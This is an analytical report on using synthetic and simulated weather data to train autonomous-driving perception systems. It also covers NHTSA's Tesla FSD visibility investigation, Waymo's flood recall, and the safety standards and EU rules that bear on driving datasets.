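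### Wet roads, raindrops and lidar

*A-BDD* (2024) describes a wider range of edits to fair-weather daytime images from BDD100K. A network estimates depth from each photograph alone, and the software then adds overcast skies, fog, sun glare with shadows, rain streaks, puddles, or reflections on a wet road. Some versions combine these effects or add drops on the lens. Each original image has 35 altered versions, covering seven types of edit at five strengths each, but none shows snow or night.

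The reflections make the road look wet, whereas simpler methods draw falling rain above a dry road. Even with reflections, a network may not classify the images as rain. A classifier trained on real photographs labelled more of the lightest mixed-rain images as fog than as rain.

To see whether the edits help, *A-BDD* took a segmentation network trained on BDD100K and trained it further on one altered version at a time. It did the same with images filtered with Albumentations, a free library of simple image filters, and tested each network on real rain images from ACDC.

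| Further training | Mean IoU in real rain |
|---|---|
| None | 50.7 |
| A-BDD rain streaks, strength 2 | 52.1 |
| A-BDD rain streaks, strength 4 | 52.0 |
| Albumentations fog | 51.3 |
| Albumentations sun glare | 51.1 |

The best gain was only 1.4 points, and this is probably an overestimate because the team compared about 50 altered sets and chose the best stage of each training run using the same ACDC images that supplied the final score. Neither of the two best versions included wet-road reflections. Artificial sun glare also slightly raised the score in rain, so part of the gain may come from general variety rather than realistic rain.

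Similar methods add weather to lidar scans. Hahner and colleagues' fog model weakens the return from every point in a clear-weather scan, and moves a point closer to the sensor if the fog's own return would be stronger. Other models add the reflections and shadows of snowflakes.

These models account for weather in the air more easily than for water or snow on the ground and cars. Ren, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Cosmos-Drive-Dreams*, note that wet surfaces absorb part of the laser's energy, so adding artificial raindrops to a scan of dry cars may leave too many points in it. Snow on a car can have the opposite effect, if Yang and Bos are right that it makes the car easier to detect. Adding snowflakes to a summer scan would not reproduce this effect.

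A team that adds fog to both camera and lidar data has to use the same fog density for both. If it sets visibility at 50 m in the images and 100 m in the lidar scans, a network that combines them will learn to rely on lidar more than it should.

Adding fog by computer also doesn't change how the drivers in the recording behave, so they don't slow down, leave larger gaps or switch on their fog lamps.

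### Building the scene in a simulator

A simulator can change how people behave as well as the weather. In CARLA, a widely used open-source simulator, developers choose the streets, traffic, weather and sensors. In 2022, researchers at ETH Zurich used it to make SHIFT, a dataset in which cloud, rain, fog, time of day and traffic density vary. Conditions change gradually during some drives, so a team can study how a network's performance changes as fog thickens or night falls.

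*FogDrive*, also made in CARLA, repeats the same scenes at several densities of fog. It has about 660 scenes and 133,000 frames, with camera, lidar and radar data and exact labels. Repeating a scene lets researchers measure the effect of fog alone, which is almost impossible on a real road because the light and traffic change too.

In these tests, training on several densities of fog worked better than training on one. Training on foggy images also worked better than using software to remove the fog before detection. Standard measures of how closely a defogged image matched the clear original did not predict how well a detector would perform on it, so an image can look better to a person or score higher on image quality without being more useful to the car.

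All of these tests used simulated fog, so their results may not hold on real roads. Simulators can also omit the effect a team wants to study. Adver-City, for example, apparently leaves out the scattering of laser light by rain and fog.

Simulated behaviour depends on what its designers thought to include. *Agent-driven Long-tail Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes how annotators listed about 80 kinds of rare situation from their own driving experience. They removed those that depended mainly on appearance, such as snow-covered roads and potholes, because these were hard to build in their simulator. For the remaining 50 or so, they wrote instructions for up to five road users per scene and revised them until the simulated road users behaved as intended. They then placed the situations on real road layouts to make more than 230 scenarios.

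This is a good way to test a planner against many versions of a known danger. Like track tests with programmed dummies, it covers only behaviour that someone thought of in advance. Because these scenarios leave out snowy roads, they also can't show how a rare manoeuvre and a slippery road combine.

### Generating video from labels or from a dashcam

World models can produce more realistic images than most simulators because they learn from real video. Ren and colleagues, who work at NVIDIA, adapted a general video model with about 20,000 hours of driving footage. Their system turns one labelled recording into new clips as follows:

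1. Software draws the recording's lanes, signs and boxes around vehicles as they would appear to the car's camera.
2. A language model rewrites a description of the scene, for example by changing a clear night to a snowy one.
3. The video model generates a front view that follows both the drawing and the description.
4. Another model extends it to as many as six cameras.
5. A vision-language model watches the clips and discards those with visible faults, such as objects that vanish or change shape.

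The drawing keeps labelled cars and lanes in the right places, but the video model can change everything else. If the model adds a pedestrian, that person has no label, and training will penalise a detector for finding them. The last step removed 3% of the clips, but it checks only how the video looks and doesn't compare it with the labels.

The car also keeps the path and speed of the original drive. A planner trained on a snowy version of a dry drive therefore learns to drive on snow as if the road were dry. Such clips are suitable for training a network to detect cars and lanes, but using them to teach a planner how fast to drive is risky.

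Waymo (2026) describes a more flexible world model based on Genie 3, a general model from Google DeepMind that turns descriptions into interactive scenes. Waymo's engineers can change the weather, the layout of a scene or the car's own actions, and the model produces camera images and lidar data. Examples include a flooded cul-de-sac, a tornado and an elephant. The model can also convert an ordinary dashcam video into what Waymo's sensors would have recorded. The announcement gives no measurements of how accurate the lidar data are or how much training on the scenes improves Waymo's driving.

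*OpenLongTail* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) generates much less of the scene. It starts with a real front-camera video of a rare event and produces only the missing side and rear views, which many driving models need. Software first estimates the car's path and the distance to each object, then uses these estimates to move parts of the front image to where they would appear in a side camera's view. For the rear cameras it uses earlier frames, since a parked van that was ahead two seconds ago may now be behind. A video model fills in the rest, using each new view to help generate the next so that neighbouring views match.

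The rare event in front of the car is therefore real, but the rest of the scene may not be. If a cyclist rode beside the car without ever entering the front view, the software has no information about the cyclist. The generated side views are plausible but not accurate. The published scores suggest that, on unfamiliar streets, they differed from the real views by roughly 55 to 61 brightness levels on a scale from 0 to 255.

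### How much synthetic weather improves scores on real roads

Ren and colleagues provide the most detailed comparison of real and mixed training data. They trained a camera detector on 2,000 or 20,000 real clips, with and without an equal number of generated ones, and tested it on 2,800 other real clips. The scores are for vehicles and use a form of average precision that tolerates some error in distance.

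| Training clips | All | Rain | Fog | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 real | 29.9 | 28.0 | 26.5 | 28.5 |
| 2,000 real, plus generated | 33.7 | 32.3 | 30.8 | 32.1 |
| 20,000 real | 45.9 | 43.2 | 41.8 | 44.8 |
| 20,000 real, plus generated | 48.9 | 46.8 | 44.2 | 47.8 |

Generated clips helped in every condition. In fog, they raised the score by 4.3 points when added to the smaller real dataset and by 2.4 points when added to the larger one. Collecting ten times as many real clips raised it by 15.3 points. These results are no reason for a team that can afford more real recordings to stop collecting them.

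The generated clips helped almost as much overall as they did in fog. Their benefit may therefore come partly from showing the same streets with many different appearances, not from teaching the network what fog looks like. A second experiment, on lane detection, supports this explanation. Ren and colleagues compared generated clips with simple Albumentations filters, again starting from 2,000 real clips. These are F1 scores out of 100, using the better of two mixing ratios for each method:

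| Training images | Rain | Fog | Night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real only | 45.8 | 52.4 | 54.7 |
| Real and filtered | 48.3 | 55.1 | 56.3 |
| Real and generated | 50.6 | 57.3 | 58.1 |

The filters produced about half as much improvement as the generated clips, with a tiny fraction of the computation. A team should therefore try filters first and count only the improvement beyond what they achieve as a benefit of the world model.

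More synthetic data isn't always better. When Ren and colleagues trained a detector that used all six cameras, adding half as many generated clips as real ones raised its fog score from 32.0 to 32.8, but adding an equal number lowered it to 31.7. Generated lidar scans raised a lidar detector's average score by one point or less, and its score for cars fell slightly. Ren and colleagues don't break the lidar results down by weather, so they give no evidence that the scans help in rain or fog.

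*Bridging Clear and Adverse Driving Conditions* (2025) tests whether synthetic weather can replace real bad-weather images altogether. An image-conversion network was trained mostly on pairs of clear and adverse scenes from CARLA, then used to convert the clear ACDC images into adverse ones. A segmentation network was then trained on the converted images.

This raised the overall score on ACDC by 1.39 points compared with training on the clear images alone. Training on ACDC's real adverse images raised it by about 3.3 points, so the synthetic images closed 42% of the gap. That is a useful gain for a team with no labelled bad-weather images. But the overall score seems to include clear images, on which the new method beat the network trained on real adverse images by 2.9 points, so the method probably closed a smaller share of the gap in bad weather alone.

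These experiments all include real images at some stage. Evidence for training on synthetic images alone is older. *Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding with Synthetic Data* cites work in which a vehicle detector trained only on a very large number of simulated images outperformed one trained on Cityscapes. That result was about detecting vehicles in general, so it doesn't show that a network can learn about real fog from a simulator.

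### Rare behaviour

Tests of rare behaviour are less common, and most use a simulator. Liu and colleagues trained Alpamayo R1, from the same family of NVIDIA driving models as Alpamayo 1.5, on different collections of clips. They then had it drive in a simulator called AlpaSim, through reconstructions of real events involving complex intersections, cyclists, uncommon vehicles and roadworks.

| Additional training clips | Driving score | Collision rate |
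|---|---|---|
| None | 0.534 | 58.8% |
| 10,000 ordinary clips | 0.716 | 11.1% |
| Ordinary clips and rare events with generated side views | 0.748 | 0% |
| Ordinary clips and rare events with real side views | 0.764 | 0% |

Ordinary clips account for 85% of the rise from 0.534 to 0.748 that Liu and colleagues emphasise. The rare events with generated views added 0.032, two-thirds of what the same events added with real views. This is a good result for such inaccurate side views. The front camera probably supplied most of what the model needed.

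The collision rates are weaker evidence than they look. Liu and colleagues describe 53 events, but the percentages fit a total of about 18 cases. If so, the fall from 11.1% to zero is a difference of two collisions.

Adding rare events from Waymo's end-to-end dataset didn't raise the average score further, and the score at complex intersections fell from 0.747 to 0.699. The generated side views don't seem to be the cause, because adding the same events with their real side views also lowered that score. NVIDIA's rare clips included 62 scenes in which a worker or police officer directed traffic, and Waymo's had none. The choice of events mattered more than whether the side views were real or generated.

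To study rare behaviour, Ren and colleagues collected 1,000 real clips showing either sharp left turns or pedestrians, cyclists and other vulnerable road users. They kept 400 for testing and generated about 3,000 versions of the other 600 with different weather and light. Adding most of these versions to a much larger training set reduced the average error in the car's predicted path from 0.774 to 0.692 in scenes with vulnerable road users, and from 1.269 to 1.186 in left turns. The error in ordinary driving barely changed.

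These clips kept the real behaviour and changed only how the scene looked. The improvement may have come from showing the network rare behaviour more often, since each of the 600 clips now had several versions. Training on the real clips repeated as many times would have tested this, but the published comparison doesn't include that test. The comparison also measures predicted paths against recorded ones, so it can't show whether the car would have avoided a collision.

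### Can a generator supply what its training data lack?

Synthetic data has strong advantages in safety and control. Nobody has to step in front of a car, and a team can repeat a scene with one detail changed. A simulator produces exact labels, and an edit that preserves the original labels requires no new labelling. Cost is a weaker argument for world models, although they are still far cheaper than driving until enough rare events occur. Liu and colleagues used 32 high-end processors for about four days to adapt their video model, and generating each clip takes further computing.

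The main objection is that a generator trained on few examples of dense fog may produce a pale haze that looks like fog but lacks the details that make fog difficult, such as the glow around headlights or false lidar points.

*AutoAWG* (2026) set out to train a video generator for bad weather but found too few suitable public videos. It used nuScenes for rain and night, and made the rest from ACDC's 4,006 still images, turning each into a 45-frame clip by gradually zooming in. Snowflakes and pedestrians stay frozen in these clips, so a generator can learn the colours of a snowy street from them, but not how snow falls or how people walk in it.

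Waymo answers that Genie 3 learned from a very wide range of videos, so it can draw on events that Waymo's cars never encountered. This is convincing for camera images, because people have filmed plenty of floods and snowstorms. It is less convincing for lidar, because ordinary videos contain no lidar data, so the model must have learned how Waymo's lidar responds from Waymo's own recordings. If those include few floods, its lidar scans of a flood are partly extrapolated. Ren and colleagues concede that generative models perform poorly on rare scenarios, and tried to reduce the problem by balancing their training footage.

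Zeng and Dong warn that world models can drift from reality over long sequences or add objects that don't exist. They also warn that better-looking video doesn't necessarily make a car drive more safely.

Synthetic data is still useful for some purposes despite these objections. Engineers can train a network on odd-looking synthetic images as long as it then does better on real recordings. They can also keep the rare part of a scene real and generate the ordinary part, as Liu and colleagues do, since a generator is most reliable where it had the most examples. Synthetic scenes can also reveal a detector's weaknesses. If a detector stops seeing a pedestrian when simulated visibility falls from 60 to 50 m, engineers can look for the same failure in real fog, though they may find that the simulator caused it.

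A safety claim needs real test data because a detector may do well in synthetic fog only because the fog is too easy. To claim with 95% confidence that its detector misses fewer than 1% of pedestrians in dense fog, a company needs about 300 separate real encounters without a single miss. A test with 100,000 generated pedestrians would give a far more precise miss rate, but only for the generator's fog. Running the same detector on the 300 real encounters and on synthetic copies of them would show how far the results differ. If they agree closely at every distance and visibility, the company can use synthetic tests to compare new versions of its software between rounds of real testing.

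## Tesla's visibility investigation and Waymo's flood recall

Many real encounters with fog, dust and floodwater happen in cars already in service. NHTSA, which investigates defects and can order recalls, has files on two such cases. Tesla's driver-assistance software was on in nine crashes in poor visibility, and an empty Waymo robotaxi drove into floodwater that its software had detected. A lack of training data could help explain either case, but neither file establishes that it was the cause.

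### Nine crashes in glare, fog and dust

Full Self-Driving (FSD) is Tesla's name for software that steers, accelerates and brakes while the driver watches the road, ready to take over. NHTSA opened its investigation on 17 October 2024, after reports of four crashes in which a Tesla entered an area of poor visibility with FSD on. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (NHTSA, 2024) lists sun glare, fog and airborne dust as examples of these conditions. One crash killed a pedestrian, and another involved a reported injury.

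On 18 March 2026, NHTSA moved the case to an engineering analysis, the more detailed stage that follows a preliminary evaluation. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), NHTSA's opening summary, lists nine crashes, still with one death, and six more recent incidents that the agency has yet to analyse. The investigation now covers about 3.2 million vehicles, up from 2.4 million, probably because the list of models runs to 2026 rather than 2024.

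NHTSA also made its question more specific. In 2024 it was investigating whether FSD reacted appropriately to poor visibility. By 2026 the alleged defect was that FSD did not detect that its vision had deteriorated and did not warn the driver properly. A car could avoid this defect without being able to drive in fog, as long as it detected the fog and gave the driver enough time to take over.

### Noticing that the cameras can't see

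Teslas used to carry radar as well as cameras. In mid-2021 Tesla began switching to cameras alone, and it sent its cars a "degradation detection system" in a software update. The system is meant to detect when the cameras can no longer see well enough and alert the driver. A car without radar depends heavily on this system, because fog affects radar less than it affects other sensors.

The warning has to come early. Suppose a car is travelling at 100 km/h towards a stationary vehicle in fog. If the driver takes two seconds to respond to an alert and then brakes at 7 m/s², the car needs about 111 metres to stop. If the camera can't detect the vehicle until it is 50 metres away, the car will reach it in 1.8 seconds, before the driver has started to brake. An alert triggered by the obstacle would therefore come too late, so the system has to react to the fog itself, before any obstacle is visible.

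NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which closed the preliminary evaluation, found that FSD often either failed to detect common conditions that impaired its cameras or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses also revealed more crashes in similar surroundings, and in each of them FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or had never detected it.

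The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023. Tesla reported it to NHTSA seven months later and began developing an update to the detection system the next day, 28 June 2024. Tesla concluded from its own analysis that the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if it had been installed. "Affected" could mean an earlier alert followed by the same collision, and even on the most generous reading the update would have made no difference to the other six. In March 2026, NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it, and was concerned about both the original system and the updated one.

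Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its internal data and labelling had prevented it from uniformly identifying and analysing crashes with FSD on. NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting for parts of the period. Mining has a similar problem, since a search can find only events that the labels describe. A company that has trouble finding its own crashes in fog would probably have even more trouble finding near misses, although NHTSA has not established that the same gaps affect Tesla's training data.

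### The July 2026 letter

NHTSA sent Tesla 24 requests on 2 July 2026 in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). Answers to several of these would help to show whether a shortage of examples contributed to the crashes.

| Subject | What NHTSA wants from Tesla |
|---|---|
| Distance | How far away the system can detect an object, and how far away it can classify one, in clear air, fog, smoke and glare |
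| Speed | How accurately it measures relative speed in the same conditions |
| Timing | How long it takes from the moment the obscured area comes into view until the system recognises it, alerts the driver and switches off |
| Datasets | The sizes of the training, validation and test sets, and how many examples of fog, glare and dust each contains |
| Errors | Counts of correct alarms, false alarms and misses, and the threshold for an alarm |
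| Alerts | Why Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow in 2024 and removed its chime |

Detection and classification are separate items because a car can detect a person without recognising that it is a person. In Tempe, Uber's car detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian.

For conditions that vary in severity, NHTSA wants the measurements together with the visibility or fog density, because a detection distance of 60 metres would be impressive with 40 metres of visibility but poor with 400. If Tesla has no such measurements, it may send comparable test data. If it has neither, it must describe how it expects performance to change, so NHTSA could receive an engineering opinion instead of a test result.

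In the letter, NHTSA limits "reduced visibility" to conditions the car can't clear, and gives ordinary rain and darkness as examples of what wipers and headlights may deal with. A finding against Tesla would therefore be little evidence of how well FSD detects pedestrians on a dark, clear night.

The dataset counts would be most informative next to the error counts. If the system missed dust far more often than fog, and Tesla had trained it on thousands of foggy scenes but only a few dusty ones, the shortage of dusty scenes would be a likely explanation. If it missed dense fog despite thousands of examples, the cameras or the alarm threshold would be more likely causes. A high threshold can delay warnings even when the training data are good. NHTSA also wants to know how Tesla has reduced false alarms and unnecessary braking since April 2023, and whether misses rose as a result.

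Another request concerns a document titled "Radar Saves Us", which Tesla had already given to the agency. NHTSA considers it relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of cameras. The document is not public, and its title alone is weak evidence of what Tesla's engineers believed about radar.

NHTSA also asks Tesla for monthly mileage, broken down by driving mode and vehicle model but not by weather. The agency could use those figures to calculate FSD's crash rate per mile. Calculating the rate in fog, or comparing it with that of human drivers, would be possible only if Tesla also knew how many of those miles were driven in fog.

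### Tesla's public claims

Tesla states on its website that FSD requires active supervision and does not make a car autonomous. The company and its chief executive, Elon Musk, have made much stronger claims elsewhere. NHTSA quotes 15 of them and asks Tesla whether each is accurate. Musk wrote that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions", in reply to a post that said it struggled in fog, rain and direct sunlight. Tesla wrote that FSD can drive in a whiteout.

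In April 2025, Tesla said that a new method it calls "direct photon-counting" eliminates the loss of vision that glare causes. NHTSA has asked for the tests behind this claim. Even if the claim is correct, it doesn't extend to fog, because counting photons more precisely can't recover the outline of a car once fog has scattered its light.

In a post that NHTSA quotes, Tesla also claimed that because its fleet drives half a million miles every 3.5 minutes, FSD can deal safely with any situation, however odd or uncommon. At that rate the fleet covers about 206 million miles a day. Thick fog is present for an estimated 0.01% of driving in North America, which would be about 20,000 of those miles, so Tesla's cars probably meet plenty of it. But foggy miles are useful for training or testing only if the cars save the recordings and someone can find them later, and Tesla has told NHTSA that its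 labelling was not good enough to find all the crashes.

Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026, with the option of an extension. Tesla could ask NHTSA to keep parts of them confidential. No reply appears to be public, and NHTSA does not appear to have announced a finding or a recall.

### An empty car in Salado Creek

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo robotaxi was driving in San Antonio, Texas, on a road with a speed limit of 40 mph (64 km/h), when it came to a flooded section. The water swept it into Salado Creek, where crews recovered it days later, as Pope (2026) reported in *Waymo issues software recall for all its vehicles*.

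Waymo filled in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), so the report gives the company's account. Waymo wrote that the car had detected "potentially untraversable flood water and proceeded at reduced speed". It described the general defect as well, writing that on higher-speed roads its cars may slow down but not stop when they detect a flooded lane they may be unable to cross. It left the cause field blank. The recall covers 3,791 vehicles with the fifth and sixth generations of Waymo's driving system.

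Another empty Waymo car had become stranded in San Antonio earlier that month, according to KEDT's *Waymo recalls almost 3,800 robotaxis after flooding incident in San Antonio* (2026). Government Technology reports that Waymo cars carrying passengers had also got stuck in floodwater in Phoenix, including during a storm in September. Waymo would therefore have had at least a few recordings of its own cars in floodwater before the San Antonio accident.

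On the day of the accident, Waymo restricted where and when its cars could drive, using weather-related controls and map changes to keep them away from faster roads when and where flooding was more likely. Four days later, its safety board decided on a recall. Waymo owns all the cars, so it could apply the restrictions without asking anyone to visit a garage. The recall report describes limits on the cars' operation, not the withdrawal of the fleet, although CultureMap San Antonio's *Waymo reboots San Antonio robotaxis after April flooding incident* (2026) says Waymo pulled all 3,791 vehicles.

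These limits were an interim remedy. NHTSA told Waymo in a letter of 11 May, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), to file an amended report once it could describe the final remedy. No amended report appears to have become public by late November.

| 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 20 April | A car enters floodwater in San Antonio, and Waymo restricts operation |
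| May | A car enters a flooded street in Atlanta; Waymo pauses service in several southern cities |
| September | Passenger service resumes in San Antonio |
| 14 October | Waymo opens the San Antonio service to everyone |
| 18 November | Cars stall on flooded streets in San Francisco, and Waymo stops its Bay Area service |
| 23 November | Waymo stops the Bay Area service again, before forecast storms |

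Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck on* (2026) reports that the Atlanta car drove into the water after Waymo had applied the interim limits. Waymo says it has since made its weather alerts respond faster, improved its detection of floodwater and changed how its cars navigate around it. KSAT's *Waymo launches fully autonomous ride-hailing service in San Antonio* (2026) mentions the improved detection in particular. Better detection would not have been enough in April, when the car did detect the water. The change in navigation matters more, but Waymo has published little about it.

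In San Francisco, one Waymo car stopped in the middle of a flooded crosswalk, and another sat in the road while its rider was told to stay inside. CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding* describes a third that was disabled and blocking traffic. In most of these cases, it is unclear whether the car's software stopped it or the water disabled it. Stopping for water is safer than floating into a creek, but a car should stop before it reaches the water and where it won't block ambulances.

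### Waymo's preparation for snow

Waymo has been more deliberate about snow. In *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025), the company claims that its system already handles rain, fog, sandstorms and freezing temperatures, and says it will prepare for snowier winters with the same systematic approach. The flood recall six months later shows that "handles rain" is too vague to describe what a car can do. The system may cope well with drops on a lens and still fail when rain collects in a dip in the road.

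Waymo has gone to cities where it will encounter snow. Arizona Daily Star's *Waymo begins fully autonomous testing in Detroit, other northern cities* (2026) names Detroit, Denver, Minneapolis, Chicago and Montreal as the first northern cities the company is exploring. In Detroit, Waymo mapped the streets, then drove them for months with specialists on board. It began tests without anyone at the wheel in October 2026. Its own employees will be the first riders, and Waymo has given no date for a public service.

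Denver is further ahead. *Driverless Waymo taxis now available for booking in Denver* (Blyn, 2026) reports that public driverless rides began there on 1 September 2026. City officials counted 60 vehicles over 50 square miles, according to Denver7's *State law leaves Denver with little control over driverless cars*. But the service opened in late summer, and Waymo was still testing its cars in snow in late November, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026). Neither the Denver launch nor the Detroit tests is yet evidence that Waymo can carry passengers through a snowstorm without a driver.

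The list of cities is better evidence of varied snow data than a large total of miles would be. If all 60 Denver cars recorded a ten-hour snowfall, Waymo would have 600 hours of snow, but all from one storm on the same streets. Several cities over several winters would add different kinds of snow, different ploughing and salting, and drivers with different habits. The number of cities doesn't show how much of this variety Waymo has collected. Hours of falling snow, hours on snow-covered roads and the number of separate storms would be more useful measures.

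Waymo is also changing its sensors. Its new taxi, the Ojai, carries the sixth-generation system, with newer cameras, radar and lidar, and can operate in winter weather, according to press reports. Better sensors may well help in falling snow. But the flood recall covers both the fifth and sixth generations, so new hardware alone did not prevent the car from making a bad decision about something it had detected.

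### Which of these failures could data fix?

More recordings would help with some of the failures in these files much more than with others.

| Failure | Example | What more recordings could do |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing the road | FSD never detected a vehicle ahead | Help if the image still contains a trace of the vehicle |
| Recognising one's own limits | FSD didn't notice that its vision had deteriorated | Probably help a lot |
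| Choosing what to do | Waymo's car slowed down and drove into the water | Test the decision, and improve the estimate of the water's depth |

Training on more images can't help a network detect a car that fog has completely hidden from the camera, so Tesla would have to add another sensor or make its cars slow down. On the earlier assumptions, a car that can detect obstacles only 50 metres ahead must drive no faster than about 57 km/h to stop in time.

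Learning to recognise poor visibility is a more promising use of data. Fog is easier to find in an archive than a distant pedestrian. A visibility meter could label hours of recordings automatically, including those with the light fog at night that vision-language models tend to miss. Glare and dust would each need separate recordings. Better detection won't help if the driver doesn't notice the alert. Tesla changed its alert from red with a chime to silent yellow, and tests on people are needed to find out whether this design change made drivers respond more slowly.

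Waymo's car had apparently detected the water and identified it as a possible hazard. Slowing down is a sensible response to many uncertain hazards because it gives the car more time to look and makes any collision less severe. It helps much less in deep water, where a slow car can still float away. If Waymo's software treated a flooded lane like other uncertain hazards, more recordings of floods would not have changed its response unless someone used them to test that rule or to train a planner that learns when to stop.

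Another possible explanation, consistent with Waymo's phrase "potentially untraversable", is that the car saw the water but couldn't tell how deep it was. Recordings of floods with measured depths could help cars judge depth, and so could a map that includes the height of the road surface. If the road at the water's edge is 60 cm higher than at the bottom of the dip, the water in the dip is about 60 cm deep.

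Waymo describes this kind of mixture more explicitly in a later recall. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), it says its cars may drive at speed into freeway construction zones because they give too much priority to avoiding other hazards, fail to recognise the zone, or both. More recordings of construction zones would address the failure to recognise them. The priorities need a design change, though engineers would need the same recordings to check that it worked.

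### Restricting operation

Both companies could also narrow the ODD so that their systems avoid conditions they can't handle. This is much faster than retraining. Waymo restricted its whole fleet on the day of the accident, long before it could have collected and labelled enough examples of floods to retrain its system. According to Transport Topics' *Waymo Issues Robotaxi Recall After San Antonio Flood Incident*, the company said it had limited access to higher-speed roads where flash floods might occur.

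Someone still has to know when the limit applies. Waymo can use forecasts, river levels and flood maps for each city, and it can stop its service from a central office. The Atlanta car and the first San Francisco pause, which came only after cars had stalled, show that this information can be incomplete or late. The approach worked as it should in Waymo's second San Francisco pause, which began at 4 a.m., before the expected storm.

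Restricting operation is harder for Tesla, because its customers drive wherever they like and fog can be so local that a forecast misses it. A rule that FSD must switch off in dense fog would depend on the same detection system that NHTSA is investigating. Restricting operation therefore doesn't remove the need for recordings of fog.

The car also needs a safe way to stop driving itself. A robotaxi can pull over, but FSD hands control to a person, who may see no better than the cameras and may have been paying little attention. The handover would be safer if the car slowed down first.

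Whether a restriction is practical depends mostly on how common the condition is. At the 0.01% estimate for thick fog, someone who drives 500 hours a year would lose the use of FSD for three minutes. Suspending a robotaxi service for every snowfall in Detroit would interrupt service for far longer, and would leave people without a ride on days when many would rather not drive. Avoidance is a reasonable long-term answer to dense fog, but it can only be a temporary answer to snow in a northern city, which is presumably why Waymo is sending cars there.

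A company that parks its fleet in bad weather also stops collecting the recordings it would need to lift the restriction. While Waymo's San Antonio service was closed to riders, the company kept testing cars on the roads with trained specialists on board. These drives could supply the missing recordings if the specialists go out during heavy rain as well as after it. Nobody should drive into deep water to get recordings, and a closed track with a flooded section would be safer for that.

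Who sets the limits varies by state. In California, Waymo needed approval from the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to expand its ODD, and received it on 21 November 2025, according to Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004*. A year later the DMV barred the company's robotaxis from the state's freeways after incidents involving construction sites and emergency vehicles, and Waymo then stopped driving on freeways in every state. Colorado gives its cities almost no say. Officials in Denver told the city council that Waymo had ticked a box to certify that its technology was safe, without any review by a public official. The city can't permit or regulate the cars' operation, so it can't set a snow limit for them.

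## From safety standards to a collection plan

A company that restricts where and when its cars operate still has to show that they are safe within those limits. Several standards and laws affect what it has to measure and document as evidence, but they largely leave it to decide how much data to collect.

### Four voluntary standards

The four standards most directly relevant to driving data are voluntary unless a contract or national law makes one compulsory.

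| Standard | Subject | What it means for data |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 | Hazards in a system that has no broken part | Find the triggering conditions, test the system in them, and search for others that nobody has thought of |
| ISO 34503 | Describing an ODD | Use common terms for roads, weather, light and traffic |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI in road vehicles | Write safety requirements for each dataset, check the data against them and keep the dataset up to date |
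| UL 4600 | Safety cases for autonomous products | Support claims about training and test data with an argument and evidence |

ISO 21448 is the most useful standard for deciding what to record. It covers triggering conditions, which are circumstances that cause unsafe behaviour in a system with no broken parts, such as fog that hides a stopped lorry from a working camera. The standard sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. Engineers can test a known hazard, then change the design or narrow the ODD until the remaining risk is acceptable. To find unknown hazards, they have to look beyond the scenarios they have already listed, for example by driving varied routes, randomly varying simulations and studying incidents after launch.

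The Tempe crash involved both kinds. Uber knew that people jaywalked, but apparently did not know how badly its software would predict the path of a person it kept reclassifying.

ISO 34503 makes gaps in a dataset easier to find because engineers can describe the ODD and the recordings in the same terms. If the ODD includes rain of up to 10 mm per hour and the wettest test recording has 4 mm per hour, the company has no evidence for rain between 4 and 10 mm per hour.

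Under UL 4600, a company writes a safety case, a structured argument that links each claim to evidence. A claim that a detector works in fog down to 100 metres would need test recordings with visibility close to 100 metres. UL 4600 sets no pass mark for the detector, and none of the four standards sets a minimum number of hours, images or encounters. A single minimum would be hard to justify, since the right amount depends on the ODD, the sensors and how much a network learns from each example.

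### European law

Article 10 of the EU's AI Act requires the training, validation and test data for high-risk AI systems to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the intended purpose. The data must also suit the place and circumstances of use. A company that trained a robotaxi on data without fog and launched it in a foggy port would struggle to meet this requirement.

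However, Article 10 does not apply directly to road vehicles. Article 2 of the Act exempts products under EU vehicle approval law from most of the Act's requirements, including this one. Articles 107 and 109 instead oblige the Commission to take those requirements into account when it writes new vehicle rules, so Article 10 can affect vehicles only through later legislation. It also sets no minimum amount of data.

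*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) is the binding rule for European robotaxis. It covers fully automated vehicles that carry passengers or goods within a predefined area, among other uses. The driving system must recognise rain, snow, fog, time of day and light level as conditions of its operational design domain (ODD). It must also anticipate leaving the ODD and bring the car to a safe stop at the boundary.

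The regulation's examples of events include a pedestrian crossing outside a crosswalk, to whom the car should respond by yielding, slowing or stopping. At up to 60 km/h, the car must avoid hitting a pedestrian who crosses in plain view at up to 5 km/h. For cut-ins, the formula resembles the one in UN Regulation 157, but with 0.25 seconds of delay instead of 0.35 if the passengers wear seat belts:

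time to collision > v / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.25 s

The car must avoid every collision above this limit, whatever the weather. Taken literally, this requirement is impossible to meet by braking alone on packed snow, where a car might decelerate at only 2 m/s². At a closing speed of 40 km/h, the limit is 1.18 seconds, but the car would need about three seconds on that surface. A company would have to keep its cars off such roads or justify different values. The regulation allows different values if the company documents its assumptions and supports them with data from cars in service.

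Manufacturers must also support the values they use in test scenarios with evidence, such as data from collection campaigns or real crashes. The European Commission adds that these values should not be limited to those in existing databases. If visibility in the densest fog a company has recorded is 80 metres, but 50 metres is foreseeable in its city, the company should test at 50 metres.

The only figure that resembles a quota is an indicative limit, given in a footnote, of one death per ten million hours of operation. To demonstrate this with 95% confidence by driving alone, a company would need about 30 million hours without a death. A hundred cars that together record almost 300,000 hours a year would take about a century. The limit applies to harm, not dataset size, and companies have to rely mainly on other evidence to show that they meet it.

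### The UN regulation

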